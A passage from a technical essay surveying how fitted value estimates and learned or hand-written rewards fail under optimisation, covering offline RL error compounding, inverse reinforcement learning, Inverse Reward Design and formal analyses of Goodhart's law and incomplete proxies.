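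Taking the maximum over actions also biases value estimates upward. Suppose n actions are equally good, and the model's estimates of their successors' values have independent errors spread evenly between −ε and ε. The errors average zero, but the largest is usually positive. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculate that each update then overestimates the value by γε(n − 1)/(n + 1) on average. For five actions, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, that is 0.06. In the worst case they consider, with five actions and a reward of 1 at a goal sixty steps away, they expect learning to fail if ε is above about 0.009. In their robot simulations, one type of neural network often learned values 10 or more above its targets, even though no true value could exceed 1.

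### Boyan and Moore's experiments

*Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Boyan and Moore, 1995) tested value iteration with several kinds of fitted model. Its programs minimise cost instead of maximising reward, so the dangerous errors are underestimates.

Their simplest task is a square with sides of length 1 and the goal in the upper right corner. The program moves in steps of 0.05 in the four compass directions, and each step costs 0.5. The true cost of reaching the goal from (x, y) is

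J*(x, y) = 20 − 10x − 10y

Both linear and quadratic regression can represent this exactly. With 256 randomly chosen states, the linear regression took over 500 rounds to reach the right answer. The quadratic regression never did, even though its fitting error was smaller throughout.

The trouble lies in the rounds before the last. After m rounds of exact value iteration, the estimate for a state is the cost of the cheapest m-step path from it. After 12 rounds this is 6 for any state more than 12 steps from the goal, and it slopes down to 0 near the goal. Least-squares fits to that surface over the whole square (with the goal as a single point) give:

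| Estimated cost after 12 rounds | Typical error | At the goal | At the centre | At the far corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Linear fit | 0.75 | 4.1 | 5.6 | 7.2 |
| Quadratic fit | 0.42 | 1.5 | 6.2 | 4.5 |

The quadratic has to bend down towards the goal, so it also bends down at the opposite corner. Along the diagonal it peaks at about x = y = 0.38, and at any point below that peak, the step that looks best leads away from the goal. The next target for the far corner is about 5, while exact value iteration would give 6.5. Boyan and Moore found that such underestimates grew with each round, until the program's choices were the opposite of the right ones. The linear fit has larger errors, but it slopes down towards the goal everywhere, so the program still moves in the right direction.

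They call a result "good" if the model fits the intermediate values and ends with the true ones, and "lucky" if the intermediate fits are poor but the final choices are optimal:

| Task | Linear | Quadratic | Local weighted regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain square | Lucky | Diverged | Good | Lucky |
| Square with puddles | – | – | Diverged | Diverged |
| Car on a hill | – | – | Good | Diverged |

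The puddles are two oval areas that carry a penalty for crossing. The car's engine is too weak for the hill, so from a slow start it has to reverse up the opposite slope to gain speed. Local weighted regression makes a separate fit around each point, so its failure in the puddle task can't come from a distant bend in a global curve. It could also fit the true value function of that task almost perfectly when given it, so being able to represent the right answer was not enough.

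### Checking values by simulation

Boyan and Moore's remedy, Grow-Support, trains the model only on states whose costs it has checked. This set of states, called the support, starts with the goal states, whose cost is 0. In each round the algorithm fits the model to the support and then tests every other sampled state. It tries each action from that state and simulates what follows, always taking the step with the lowest predicted cost. A simulation passes if it reaches the goal at a cost no more than a small margin above the model's prediction. If at least one simulation passes, the algorithm adds the state to the support and records the lowest cost achieved as that state's cost.

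With quadratic regression on the plain square, the support grew from 4 states to 12 and then to all 256 in three rounds. The last jump was possible because the costs near the goal were correct and the true cost is linear, so the quadratic fitted to 12 states extrapolated accurately enough to the rest, as the simulations confirmed. On the hill, 50 of the 256 states never passed the simulation test, all of them near a sudden jump in the true cost, but the program's choices were optimal for the other 206. Grow-Support reached near-optimal behaviour with every combination in the table, usually with no more computation than value iteration.

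The check needs a simulator that can start from any state and reproduce the effects of every action. If the same action can have different effects, it also needs several simulations per state, which Boyan and Moore say would require more computation. The check catches only underestimates, so a path that takes a detour to the goal can pass if the model predicted a high cost. The algorithm never revises a state's cost after adding the state to the support.

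Sutton, in another paper titled *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, replied a year later with good results on all three control tasks. He laid several overlapping grids over the state space and used one on/off feature for each tile, so the model is still linear in its weights, but an update in one place affects only nearby states. His program also learned from the states it encountered while acting, instead of a fixed sample. Because he changed the features and the data together, the results don't show which change mattered more. (Boyan and Moore's local regression failed on the puddles, so local fitting alone may not be enough.)

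Sutton also disputed the case for simulated outcomes. His program did substantially worse when it learned only from the actual outcomes of complete trials than when it learned from a mixture of outcomes and its own estimates. This is evidence against using outcomes as the only training targets, but he didn't test Grow-Support.

### Errors that multiply over the horizon

Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) prove in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* that better features and broader data may not be enough, even together. They assume that the value of every policy, or rule for choosing actions, is an exact weighted sum of d known features, and that the data cover every direction in feature space as evenly as possible. Even so, any method may need on the order of (d/2)^H samples to estimate the value of a single given policy over H steps. The policy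 is fixed in advance, so the difficulty does not come from taking a maximum.

In their example with eight features, each step has four ordinary states, which appear in the data, and one special state, which is absent from the data. Four of the features belong to the first of two actions, and the other four belong to the second. Under the first action, each ordinary state has its own feature, equal to 1. The special state has ½ on each of these four features, so its estimated value is half the sum of their weights. The first action leads from every ordinary state to the special state of the next step.

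Suppose the fit for the last step makes the values of all four ordinary states 0.01 too high. The special state's value is then too high by 4 × ½ × 0.01 = 0.02. One step earlier, the ordinary states' values under the first action come from that special state, so they are also 0.02 too high, and the special state's value is 0.04 too high. After ten steps the error is 10.24, which exceeds 10, the largest possible total of ten rewards of at most 1 each. Sampling error falls with the square root of the sample size, so cancelling a factor of 2¹⁰ requires 4¹⁰, or about a million, times as many samples.

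A factor of two is small compared with the garlic cubic's error at ten cloves. It would hardly matter in a one-step problem, where Wang and colleagues note that ordinary least squares works well under the same assumptions. Fitting a preference model to ratings is a one-step problem in this sense.

The error grows because the special state is outside the range of the data. A state at the average of the four ordinary states would have a value of ¼ on each feature, and its error would stay at 0.01. *Stable Function Approximation in Dynamic Programming* (1995) proves convergence for a class of models that includes k-nearest-neighbour, which predicts the average of the closest recorded values and so can't magnify their errors. But such a model also can't predict a value above the highest one recorded. Zanette, Lazaric and colleagues (2019) seek a compromise with a linear method that limits the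 amplification by building its predictions from estimates at selected "anchor" states.

Wang and colleagues identify two assumptions that restore guarantees. One is that the states the policy reaches next resemble those in the data. Their error bound includes a factor for the mismatch at each step, and these factors multiply. Over ten steps, a factor of 1.1 compounds to 2.6 and a factor of 4 to about a million.

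The other condition is completeness, which requires that applying one round of value iteration for the given policy to any weighted sum of the features produces another weighted sum of the same features. Quadratics on Boyan and Moore's square fail the equivalent condition for the lowest-cost action, because the intermediate costs are flat and then bend. Adding a feature never makes the true value function harder to represent, but it can break completeness, because applying value iteration to the new feature must also produce a weighted sum of the features. Quadratic features satisfy completeness in some control problems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. Thrun and Schwartz mention Bradtke's convergence proof for a quadratic model in this setting, the only such proof they knew of for a generalising model.

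Recording whole trajectories can also reduce the number of samples needed. Tkachuk and Weisz (2024), in *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL*, assume that every policy's value is linear in the features and that the data cover everything any policy can reach. Earlier work had shown that the number of samples needed can still grow with the number of states when the data are separate transitions. Tkachuk and Weisz show that complete trajectories remove this dependence. Their method skips over certain states, which is easy if the data record what happened afterwards.

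Tkachuk, Szepesvári and Tan (2025), in *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL*, improve the bound and extend the approach to estimating the value of a given policy when the policy that generated the data is known. For finding a good policy, their sample size scales as C³H⁷d³/ε², where C measures how well the data cover other policies' behaviour, H is the number of steps, d is the number of features and ε is the permitted loss. With C = 2, ten steps, eight features and a loss of 1, this is about 41 billion trajectories, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The result describes how the data requirement grows and should not be used to plan the size of a dataset.

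### Learning from fixed data

Offline reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from a fixed dataset and can't try anything new, combines both problems. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, explains that taking the maximum over actions can select one that nobody took in that state. If the model overestimates that action's value, the dataset has nothing to correct the estimate, and the error spreads to earlier states.

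*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) proposed keeping the policy close to the data by training a second model to generate actions likely under the dataset and choosing among those. Conservative Q-learning instead lowers the estimated values of unfamiliar actions that the current policy favours, much as conservative objective models do for one-step designs. *SMAC* (2026) still describes most offline methods as staying near the recorded actions, excluding unseen actions from the targets, or lowering their estimated values. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (September 2026) also starts from the problem that extrapolated values enter the next round of targets.

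Caution and completeness together don't guarantee success if the data cover only what the best policy does. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026), in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, construct a problem with four candidate value functions. One opening move leads to a region where the data show the right action, and the other to a region where they don't. The best achievable value is 1 in both regions, so the program can't work out from the value function which region is safe. The opening moves also differ slightly in immediate reward, but detecting a difference of Δ takes on the order of 1/Δ² samples. A clear gap between the best and second-best actions removes the difficulty, and a penalty for departing from a reference policy can also remove it.

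Errors can also build up when the data are plentiful and cover the task well. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) generated up to a billion transitions for each of four simulated robot tasks, about a thousand times the usual amount. None of the four standard methods they tested solved all the tasks, and all four failed completely on the hardest, which involves moving eight cubes. Using larger models, with up to 591 million parameters, didn't fix this.

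Park and colleagues built a simple task in which the program must learn a long sequence of correct actions, and one mistake sends it back to the start. They compared targets that use one recorded step before relying on the model's estimate with targets that use 64. Both versions matched their own targets about equally well, but the one-step version was much further from the true values, and its error grew with distance from the end of the task. Comparing the model with its targets would not have revealed this error, because the targets were partly based on the model's own estimates.

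Longer targets give errors fewer rounds to accumulate, and they improved results on many of the robot tasks. The best results came from also splitting each task into subgoals, though no method mastered all four. But longer targets have a drawback when the data are fixed, because the recorded steps reflect whatever policy produced them. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) notes that this makes it unclear which policy the learned values describe. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that learning from segments of fixed length can make the best policy indistinguishable from a worse one, even with unlimited data.

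## Rewards inferred from demonstrations

The programs in the previous section learned from a reward that a designer had written down, but for many tasks such a reward is hard to write. Abbeel and Ng can both drive, but they say in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) that they could not confidently write a reward function for driving well. They would have to weight following distance, speed, choice of lane and much else, so it is far easier for them to demonstrate good driving.

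In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes what an expert does in each state and looks for a reward that would explain that behaviour. The inferred reward is a preference model, with the expert's actions as its data. Arora and Doshi (2021), in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, name ambiguity as a critical difficulty because many rewards fit the same behaviour, including a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy equally good.

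*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) handles large state spaces by making the reward a weighted sum of features, like the flat-hunter's score. The reward is R(s) = w·φ(s), where φ(s) lists the features of state s and w their weights.

Their method avoids the zero reward by looking for the weights under which the expert outperforms other policies by the widest margin, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. The weights need a limit, because doubling them all doubles the margin without changing the best policy. Course slides from Brown University (2024) therefore include a bound on their size.

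### Matching the expert's features

Abbeel and Ng bound the features as well. Each feature lies between 0 and 1, and the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, so no state has a reward above 1 or below −1. They then total each feature over time, with later steps discounted:

μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

These are the same totals as the successor features described earlier, and the value of a policy π is w·μ(π). Suppose a program finds a policy whose totals are within a distance ε of the expert's. For any weights within the bounds,

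|w·μ(π) − w·μ(expert)| ≤ ‖w‖₂ × ‖μ(π) − μ(expert)‖₂ ≤ ε

The program therefore earns almost as much as the expert by the expert's own standards, without anyone knowing what those standards are.

In a driving simulator, a demonstrator drove for two minutes, avoiding collisions and favouring the right lane. The demonstrator spent 59.8% of the time in the right lane, 20.3% in the middle and 13.3% on the left, compared with 60.4%, 22.9% and 9.0% for the learned policy. Across the six features reported, out of fifteen, the largest gap is 4.2 percentage points. Whatever weights the driver gives these six features, they can make the average reward per step differ by at most 0.042 between the demonstrator and the learned policy.

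The learned weights are less trustworthy than the policy. In another demonstration, the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored all other cars, crashing into any in the way. The policy learned to do the same, but the learned reward put a small positive weight on collisions, though the driver was supposed to be indifferent to them. Abbeel and Ng say that their theory guarantees nothing about the weights.

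They also calculate how many demonstrations are enough to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the program loses no more than a tenth of the largest possible total reward. The number is about 19,000 for fifteen features and would be about 420,000 for the 230 features of a quadratic in twenty inputs. The guarantee is very conservative, since two minutes of driving was evidently enough in the simulator.

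The guarantee weakens if the true reward isn't a weighted sum of the features. The possible loss then grows by up to 2/(1 − γ) times the largest error of the best weighted sum, the same multiplier as in the room-temperature example.

### A faster road

Inverse reinforcement learning runs an optimiser during fitting, which gives it a safeguard that the flat-hunter's model lacked. If the current weights lead the program to an extreme, its feature totals no longer match the expert's, and the next round corrects the weights. This safeguard works only for extremes that the program can reach in the demonstrated environment.

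Suppose a driver gives demonstrations on a road where the car can't go faster than 100 km/h. The features are x and x², where x is the speed in km/h divided by 100. The driver's true reward is 0.6x − 0.3x², which peaks at 100 km/h, so the driver holds that speed and both features average 1.

In this example, the simpler of Abbeel and Ng's two algorithms starts from a policy that leaves the car parked, so both features average 0. The algorithm's first weights are the expert's averages minus the policy's, which makes the reward x + x². The best speed under that reward is 100 km/h. At that speed the policy's features match the expert's exactly, so the algorithm stops with a policy that does as well as the expert on this road.

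Then someone uses the learned reward on a motorway with a car that can do 200 km/h. The learned reward is 6 at that speed and 2 at 100 km/h, so the program drives at top speed. The true reward at 200 km/h is 0, the same as for a parked car, compared with 0.3 at 100 km/h. The learned weight on x² has the wrong sign, but the demonstrations couldn't show whether the driver drove at 100 km/h out of preference or because the car could go no faster.

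The guarantee compares two policies in the same environment. On the motorway, the program has no expert averages to match and can use only the weights. The value of x² is also now 4, which is outside the bounds on the features.

Arora and Doshi count transfer among the advantages of learning a reward. They argue that a slight change in the environment can make a learned policy useless, while the reward still applies and probably just needs extending to any new states. This is convincing when the change is, for example, a slippery surface on the same road. On the motorway, however, the problem is how to extend the reward to new states.

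### Polynomial candidates

Someone had to choose x² as a feature in that example. *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki, 2024) describes a way to automate this choice. The candidate features are the state variables, their squares and their pairwise products, so a cart and pole with four state variables has 14 candidates.

The justification for quadratic features is that a policy that matches the expert's averages of s and s² also matches the variance of s, because the variance is the average of the square minus the square of the average. If the features include products of pairs of variables, the policy matches the covariances too.

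Matching the expert's mean and standard deviation limits how far the policy can stray, though Baimukashev and colleagues don't make this point. By Chebyshev's inequality, a quantity is more than k standard deviations from its mean at most 1/k² of the time. If an expert's speed averages 90 km/h with a standard deviation of 5 km/h, any policy that matches both figures is outside the range from 65 to 115 km/h at most 4% of the time. This holds even if the quadratic reward is badly wrong at higher speeds. It stops holding once somebody optimises the reward on a different road, because nothing there makes the policy match the expert's figures.

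One method of selecting features assumes that the probability of an expert's trajectory rises exponentially with its total reward. The log probability is then a weighted sum of the trajectory's features, so useful features should correlate with it. The method estimates the probabilities from how densely the demonstrations cover each state, tests each candidate feature separately, and keeps those most strongly related to the log probability. This is quick, but a state can also be common because every route passes through it, whether or not the expert values it.

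They tested the method on three standard control tasks: swinging up a pendulum, balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), and swinging a two-link arm above a line (Acrobot). The experts were programs trained on the true reward. These are the average true rewards of the learned policies over ten simulations, where higher is better:

| Task | State variables only | All candidates | Hand-picked | Selected | Benchmark with true reward |
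|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −468 | −221 | −214 | −217 | −157 |
| CartPole | 8 | 115 | 93 | 455 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −500 | −132 | −500 | −135 | −74 |

The state variables alone failed on all three tasks, so the nonlinear features were needed. On CartPole the selected features did four times as well as the full set, which Baimukashev and colleagues attribute to noise or spurious correlations among the extra features. They say that the method reached benchmark results on every task, but this overstates the result on Acrobot, where the policy took about 135 steps to reach the line and the benchmark took 74.

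All the tests used the same pendulum, cart or arm as the demonstrations, from varied starting positions. Nobody tried the learned reward with a heavier pole or a longer track, so the results show that quadratic features can reproduce the behaviour, but not whether the reward still works when the system changes. The pendulum is also a favourable case for quadratic features, because its true reward is a sum of squares. Baimukashev and colleagues suggest adding higher powers to match more of the expert's statistics. This would probably improve the match on the demonstrated task, but it would also give the reward steeper tails, like those of the garlic cubic.

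### Similarity in place of a fixed basis

Levine, Popović and Koltun (2011), in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, do without a list of curved features. A Gaussian process assumes that similar states have similar rewards, and measures similarity with a function called a kernel. Theirs is

k(x, x′) = β exp(−½ Σⱼ λⱼ(xⱼ − x′ⱼ)²)

where β sets how much rewards vary overall and λⱼ sets how much feature j matters. The program learns both from the demonstrations. It predicts the reward of a new state from that state's similarity to a set of reference states, which include all the states the expert visited.

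Far from the reference states every similarity is close to zero, so the prediction returns to the model's starting assumption, an average of 0 with variance β. The garlic readings show how this works, although Levine and colleagues' program has to infer rewards from actions and never sees any readings. With the kernel 4 exp(−(x − x′)²/8), the model predicts:

| Cloves | Predicted utility | Standard deviation | True utility |
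|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.14 | 0.13 | 2.31 |
| 6 | 1.78 | 1.32 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 2.00 | 0.96 |

A program that maximises the predicted utility chooses 1.8 cloves for any higher limit, which is a very good choice.

But this depends on where zero lies. Choices determine utility only up to a constant, so an analyst could subtract 3 from every reading and still describe the same tastes. The readings would then be −3, −1, −0.5 and −1. Far from the data the model would still predict about 0, which is now better than anything observed, so the program would choose about seven cloves. Rewards that are never positive, like the pendulum's, make this mistake more likely.

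A program can avoid this error by taking the standard deviation into account. At seven cloves, the shifted model predicts 0.29 with a standard deviation of 1.78. A program that maximises the prediction minus one standard deviation scores seven cloves at −1.49 and two cloves at −0.5, so it goes back to about two.

Other kernels behave differently beyond the data. A linear kernel gives a linear model again, so predictions continue in a straight line while the uncertainty grows. Levine and colleagues also use a kernel that passes each feature through an S-shaped curve before comparing states, which makes all very large values look nearly the same. Its predictions level off, but its uncertainty also largely stops growing, so a cautious program gets less warning that it has left the data.

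In one test of a Gaussian process method for inferring rewards, the expert drives as fast as possible on a highway but never at more than twice the speed of traffic when a police vehicle is within two car lengths. The penalty depends on the combination of speed and police proximity, so a reward that weights the two separately can't express it. With discrete features, earlier methods did nearly as well as the Gaussian process on the training highway but much worse than it on four new random highways. The rewards they had learned reproduced the expert's behaviour on the training highway without capturing the reasons for it.

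Levine and colleagues acknowledge that they chose tasks that are hard for linear rewards, and expect that linear methods would do about as well if good features were known. The new highways had the same kinds of vehicles in new places, so they tested new arrangements more than extreme feature values. Their program used only the predicted average. They suggested a "conservative" policy that avoids states with uncertain rewards, but didn't test one.

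### Inverse Reward Design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) tested that kind of caution on rewards that a designer writes by hand. In one example, an engineer builds a robot to cross grass and dirt. She writes a reward that works well on her training map, which contains no lava, but the robot later encounters lava. The paper treats her reward as evidence about what she wants, but only for the training map.

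Let w̃ be the weights she wrote, w the weights she really wants, and φ̃ the average features of the behaviour that w̃ produces on the training map. They assume she is more likely to write weights that lead to good behaviour there:

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β w·φ̃)

Here β measures how good she is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this into a distribution over the true weights:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

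Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over all the rewards the designer could have written. Since the training map has no lava, the lava entry of φ̃ is 0 whatever she writes. The weight on lava therefore drops out of both the exponential and Z(w), and remains as uncertain as it was before she wrote anything. Z(w) is hard to compute, so in one of the paper's approximations the robot treats φ̃ as the average features of β demonstrations it has watched, and runs inverse reinforcement learning on those.

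Suppose reaching the target adds 1 to a route's score and each dirt square subtracts 0.05. A short route crosses four dirt squares and two lava squares, and a detour crosses ten dirt squares. The designer never mentioned lava, so a robot that reads the reward literally gives it a weight of 0. The short route then scores 0.8 and the detour 0.5. If the robot instead treats the weight as uncertain, anywhere from −1 to 1 with an average of 0, it still takes the short route when it maximises expected reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot judge each route by the worst weights in a sample from the distribution. At a lava weight of −1, the short route scores −1.2 and the detour still scores 0.5, so the robot takes the detour.

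Worst-case planning, like the garlic model, depends on where the features' zero point is set. Shifting the features so that one option has all zeros makes that option's reward 0 under any weights. The robot then picks it unless another option is better under every set of weights. In a preliminary comparison, the robot did best when it measured rewards relative to the average features from the training map.

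The main experiment used grid maps that were 70% dirt and 30% grass for training, and 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass for testing. There were four versions:

- The robot had a feature for each terrain, including one for lava that had always been zero.
- Two sensors agreed about every terrain in training, but on lava one reported grass and the other reported the target.
- The robot had 50 raw sensor readings and no lava feature, and the designer's reward was a linear regression on the readings from safe terrain and the target.
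- The designer's reward used a classifier that labelled every square as dirt, grass or target.

Cautious robots entered lava in a smaller share of runs than robots that took the reward literally, even when no feature indicated lava. The classifier version was much harder for both. The classifier had to give each lava square one of the three familiar labels, and a single square labelled as the target could be enough to attract the robot.

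A robot that never moved would score perfectly on this measure, so the experiment doesn't show how much reward caution gives up. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot that avoids lava in this way would also avoid "a giant pot of gold". If the two unfamiliar squares in the example were worth +1 each, the short route would score 2.8, which is 2.3 more than the detour. If they were lava at −1 each, the detour would score 1.7 more than the short route. The designer's reward doesn't indicate which is true, so the researchers expect follow-up questions to the designer to be important. Including more kinds of terrain in the design process can also reduce the uncertainty. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward for each of several environments, and the method combines them as separate pieces of evidence.

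The method handles a feature that was absent from training more directly than a familiar feature at an unfamiliar value. Suppose speed, x, is the only feature on the 100 km/h road, and the designer's reward makes the car drive at 100. If the planner assumes this is the behaviour she wanted, every plausible weight on x is positive. All of those weights give 200 km/h the highest reward on the motorway, so the car drives at 200 even when it plans for the worst of them.

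Adding x² as a feature helps, with each weight limited to between −1 and 1. The reward x − 0.5x² also makes 100 km/h the best speed on the old road, so it remains a candidate. It gives 0.5 at 100 km/h and 0 at 200 km/h, so a planner that compares rewards with those at the old speed stays at 100 km/h. The squared feature caused problems in Abbeel and Ng's algorithm but helps here because the planner considers all the weights that fit instead of choosing one set.

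Someone still has to include a nonlinear feature with the right shape. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot whose features are the red, green and blue values of the ground. Probably no weighted sum of these values comes close to the true reward, so the method can't be expected to perform well however carefully the robot plans.

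## Formal accounts of proxies that fail under optimisation

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, sort the failures that Goodhart's law covers into four types: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. These types often occur together, but a remedy for one may not help with another.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose 1,000 flats have true values spread normally around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and each flat's score adds an independent error of the same size. On average the top-scoring flat has a score of about 4.6 but a true value of only 2.3, because a flat usually needs a lucky error to come first. With a million flats, the figures are about 6.9 and 3.4. The score exaggerates, yet a longer search still finds a better flat. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, an essay on this kind of error, gives the reason: extreme values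 of either part are so rare that the likeliest route to a high score is a medium amount of both. (Errors with much heavier tails can break this pattern.)

The garlic cubic, where true utility fell as the search widened, is a case of extremal Goodhart. Manheim and Garrabrant divide this type into model insufficiency and change of regime. In model insufficiency, one relationship holds everywhere, but the model only approximates it. In their example, an analyst fits a low-degree polynomial because the higher-order terms are small in the observed region, and optimisation then moves to a region where those terms are large. In a change of regime, the relationship itself differs beyond some boundary. For instance, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than its design allows. A formula for storm damage that works in ordinary weather would then fail in a gale, and even perfect readings from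 ordinary weather would not reveal this beforehand.

Manheim and Garrabrant attribute many cases of model insufficiency to underfitting, which suggests that a higher-degree polynomial would help. It would if the true function were a polynomial, but the garlic curve isn't one, and extra powers of x stop being reliable at about 5.24 cloves. The quadratic also led to a better choice than the cubic, even though it fitted worse.

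The other two types can occur even if the formula was right at first. In causal Goodhart, acting on the proxy changes its relationship to the goal. A wind-speed model may pick good sites for windmills until there are enough windmills to slow the wind. In adversarial Goodhart, someone exploits the proxy. An estate agent who learns that a website ranks flats by floor area may start counting the balcony.

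### Proxies that leave something out

A designer can't use this classification to determine when a proxy is bound to fail. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove conditions under which a proxy must fail if it omits something a person values. In their model, a robot changes the world on a person's behalf. The world has L features (they call them attributes), and the person's utility rises with each one. Resources are limited, so eventually the robot can raise one feature only by lowering another. The proxy also rises with each feature it includes, but it includes fewer than L.

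One of their examples is a service that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four features sum to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure.

Suppose the service starts with revenue and engagement quality at 3 each and the other two features at 6 each, so true utility, the sum of all four, is 18. If the robot trades the two omitted features evenly for the two in the proxy, true utility first rises to 20, with all four features at 5. The robot then continues until revenue and engagement quality are at 7.07 and the other two are at 0. At that point the proxy reaches its maximum of 14.1, and true utility has fallen to 14.1 because the omitted features no longer add anything.

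Their first theorem is that if optimisation settles at some state, every omitted feature is at its lowest possible value there. If one were higher, the robot could lower it slightly without changing the proxy and use the freed resources to increase a feature the proxy includes. This would raise the proxy, so optimisation could not have settled there.

That need not be bad for the person. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem adds a condition called compactness, which requires that, for any level of utility u, the states that satisfy the resource limit and are worth at least u form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, a large enough change in any direction must make the world either impossible or worse than u. If the condition holds, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes true utility down to u or below, provided that an omitted feature can fall far enough. If it fails, the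 robot can maximise at least one incomplete proxy without this happening.

The recommendation service doesn't quite fit the second theorem because the squares grow again below zero. Pushing diversity to −5 would therefore use up resources instead of freeing them. True utility ends at 14.1 however low the features are allowed to go.

### Three remedies

One remedy is to make the robot leave the omitted features unchanged, so that any gain in a suitable proxy is a real gain. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect it to remain difficult for the robot to avoid affecting a large and perhaps unknown set of things.

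Another is to change the proxy as the world changes. They define a feature's sensitivity as the utility gained per unit of resource spent on it. In the recommendation example, a feature at level s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s). At the start this is 1/6 for revenue and engagement quality and 1/12 for the other two, so trading diversity for revenue is worthwhile. At 5 the sensitivities are equal, and the person should stop the robot or give it a new proxy. In general, if the proxy includes the most sensitive features and the robot doesn't waste resources, small steps are certain to increase true utility. (A robot free to waste resources might destroy a great deal of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, and the only safe response would be to switch it off immediately.)

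The third remedy combines the other two. At each stage the proxy includes only the most and least sensitive features, and the robot keeps everything else constant. If returns are diminishing, this converges to the best possible state. Box's staged experiments similarly used a new local model every few steps.

### Neth's criticism

Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophy paper, argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong a condition. Neth's example has two features, happiness x and beauty y, with true utility x + y and a resource limit of 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best state has both features at 3.32, for a total of 6.64. The proxy is x alone, so the robot drives y to its lowest allowed value:

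| Start (x, y) | Lowest allowed y | True utility at start | True utility at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3 | 0 | 6 | 4.25 |
| 2, 2 | 0 | 4 | 4.25 |
| 2, 2 | −100 | 4 | −95.7 |

Compactness holds in all three rows, but in the second the robot leaves the person slightly better off. Compactness alone is not enough to show that optimisation does harm, because the theorem also needs an omitted feature that can fall a long way. In the last row (added here to Neth's two), the robot gives up 100 units of beauty for the last 0.07 of happiness.

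Compactness is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a worst possible value. If nothing can be worth less than 0, then every state that satisfies the resource limit is worth at least 0, however negative y is, so the set of these states is unbounded and therefore not compact. Neth passes x + y through an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. This preserves the ranking of states, so the robot still makes a bad choice, but compactness no longer holds.

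Neth proposes two alternatives. Minimal Balance requires that in every state with the highest possible true utility, some omitted feature is above its minimum. Since the robot minimises all the omitted features, it can't reach any of these states. Actual Balance requires that some omitted feature is above its minimum today, and that every feasible state with this feature at its minimum is worse than today's. If this condition holds, the robot does harm. All three rows satisfy Minimal Balance, but the second fails Actual Balance because the robot's final state there is better than its starting state. Both conditions depend only on how true utility ranks states, so the S-shaped curve doesn't affect them.

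Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion. The theorem already guarantees that the robot minimises the omitted features, and Actual Balance adds that minimising one of them is worse than doing nothing. But a designer can ask of each omitted feature whether minimising it would be worse than doing nothing, and can answer without a full utility function. Neither condition predicts when the decline will begin, and Neth acknowledges that the results concern only the long run.

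Neth also doubts the remedies, because calculating sensitivities requires measuring every feature and its effect on true utility, and anyone who could do that would have little need for a proxy. Neth more modestly suggests optimising until true utility starts to fall, then stopping and building a better proxy. This requires knowing only whether true utility is rising or falling, though the effects of optimisation may be delayed and changes in utility may have other causes.

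It also requires a gradual decline that somebody can notice, but the garlic program jumped straight from two cloves to the limit.

### Is a missing power an omitted feature?

Neth separates proxies that omit features from proxies whose formula is too simple, and notes that the model doesn't directly cover the second kind. Absorbing nonlinearity into the features blurs this distinction. If x³ counts as a feature, a formula without an x³ term omits a feature, and the theorem might seem to apply.

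The proof does not cover features such as x and x³, because it lowers one omitted feature while leaving the rest unchanged, and x³ cannot be lowered while x stays fixed. The possible values of x and x³ form a curve, and the robot has no resources to move from one to the other.

Take two people whose true utilities for x between 0 and 20 are

u₁(x) = x − 0.01x³

u₂(x) = x + 0.01x³

An analyst with data between 0 and 2 uses the proxy x. The missing term is at most 0.08 in size in that range, so the proxy fits both people well. The program chooses x = 20 for both. At that point, the first person's utility is −60, compared with 3.85 at the true peak near x = 5.8. The second person's utility is 100, the highest possible. If x³ were an omitted feature in the theorem's sense, it would end at its minimum of 0 in the second case, but it ends at its maximum of 8,000.

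So a missing power can be disastrous or harmless depending on its sign, which noisy data from the observed range may not reveal. *All I know is Goodhart* describes the same symmetry more generally. Fearing that optimising a proxy will do harm assumes something about the true utility, because optimisation would raise some possible utilities even faster than the proxy itself. In the essay's example, maximising the pieces of metal a factory makes would be excellent for someone who valued twice the number of pieces minus the number of real nails. People worry about the proxy because nobody wants that. For x³, the corresponding reason to worry would be a belief that returns diminish.

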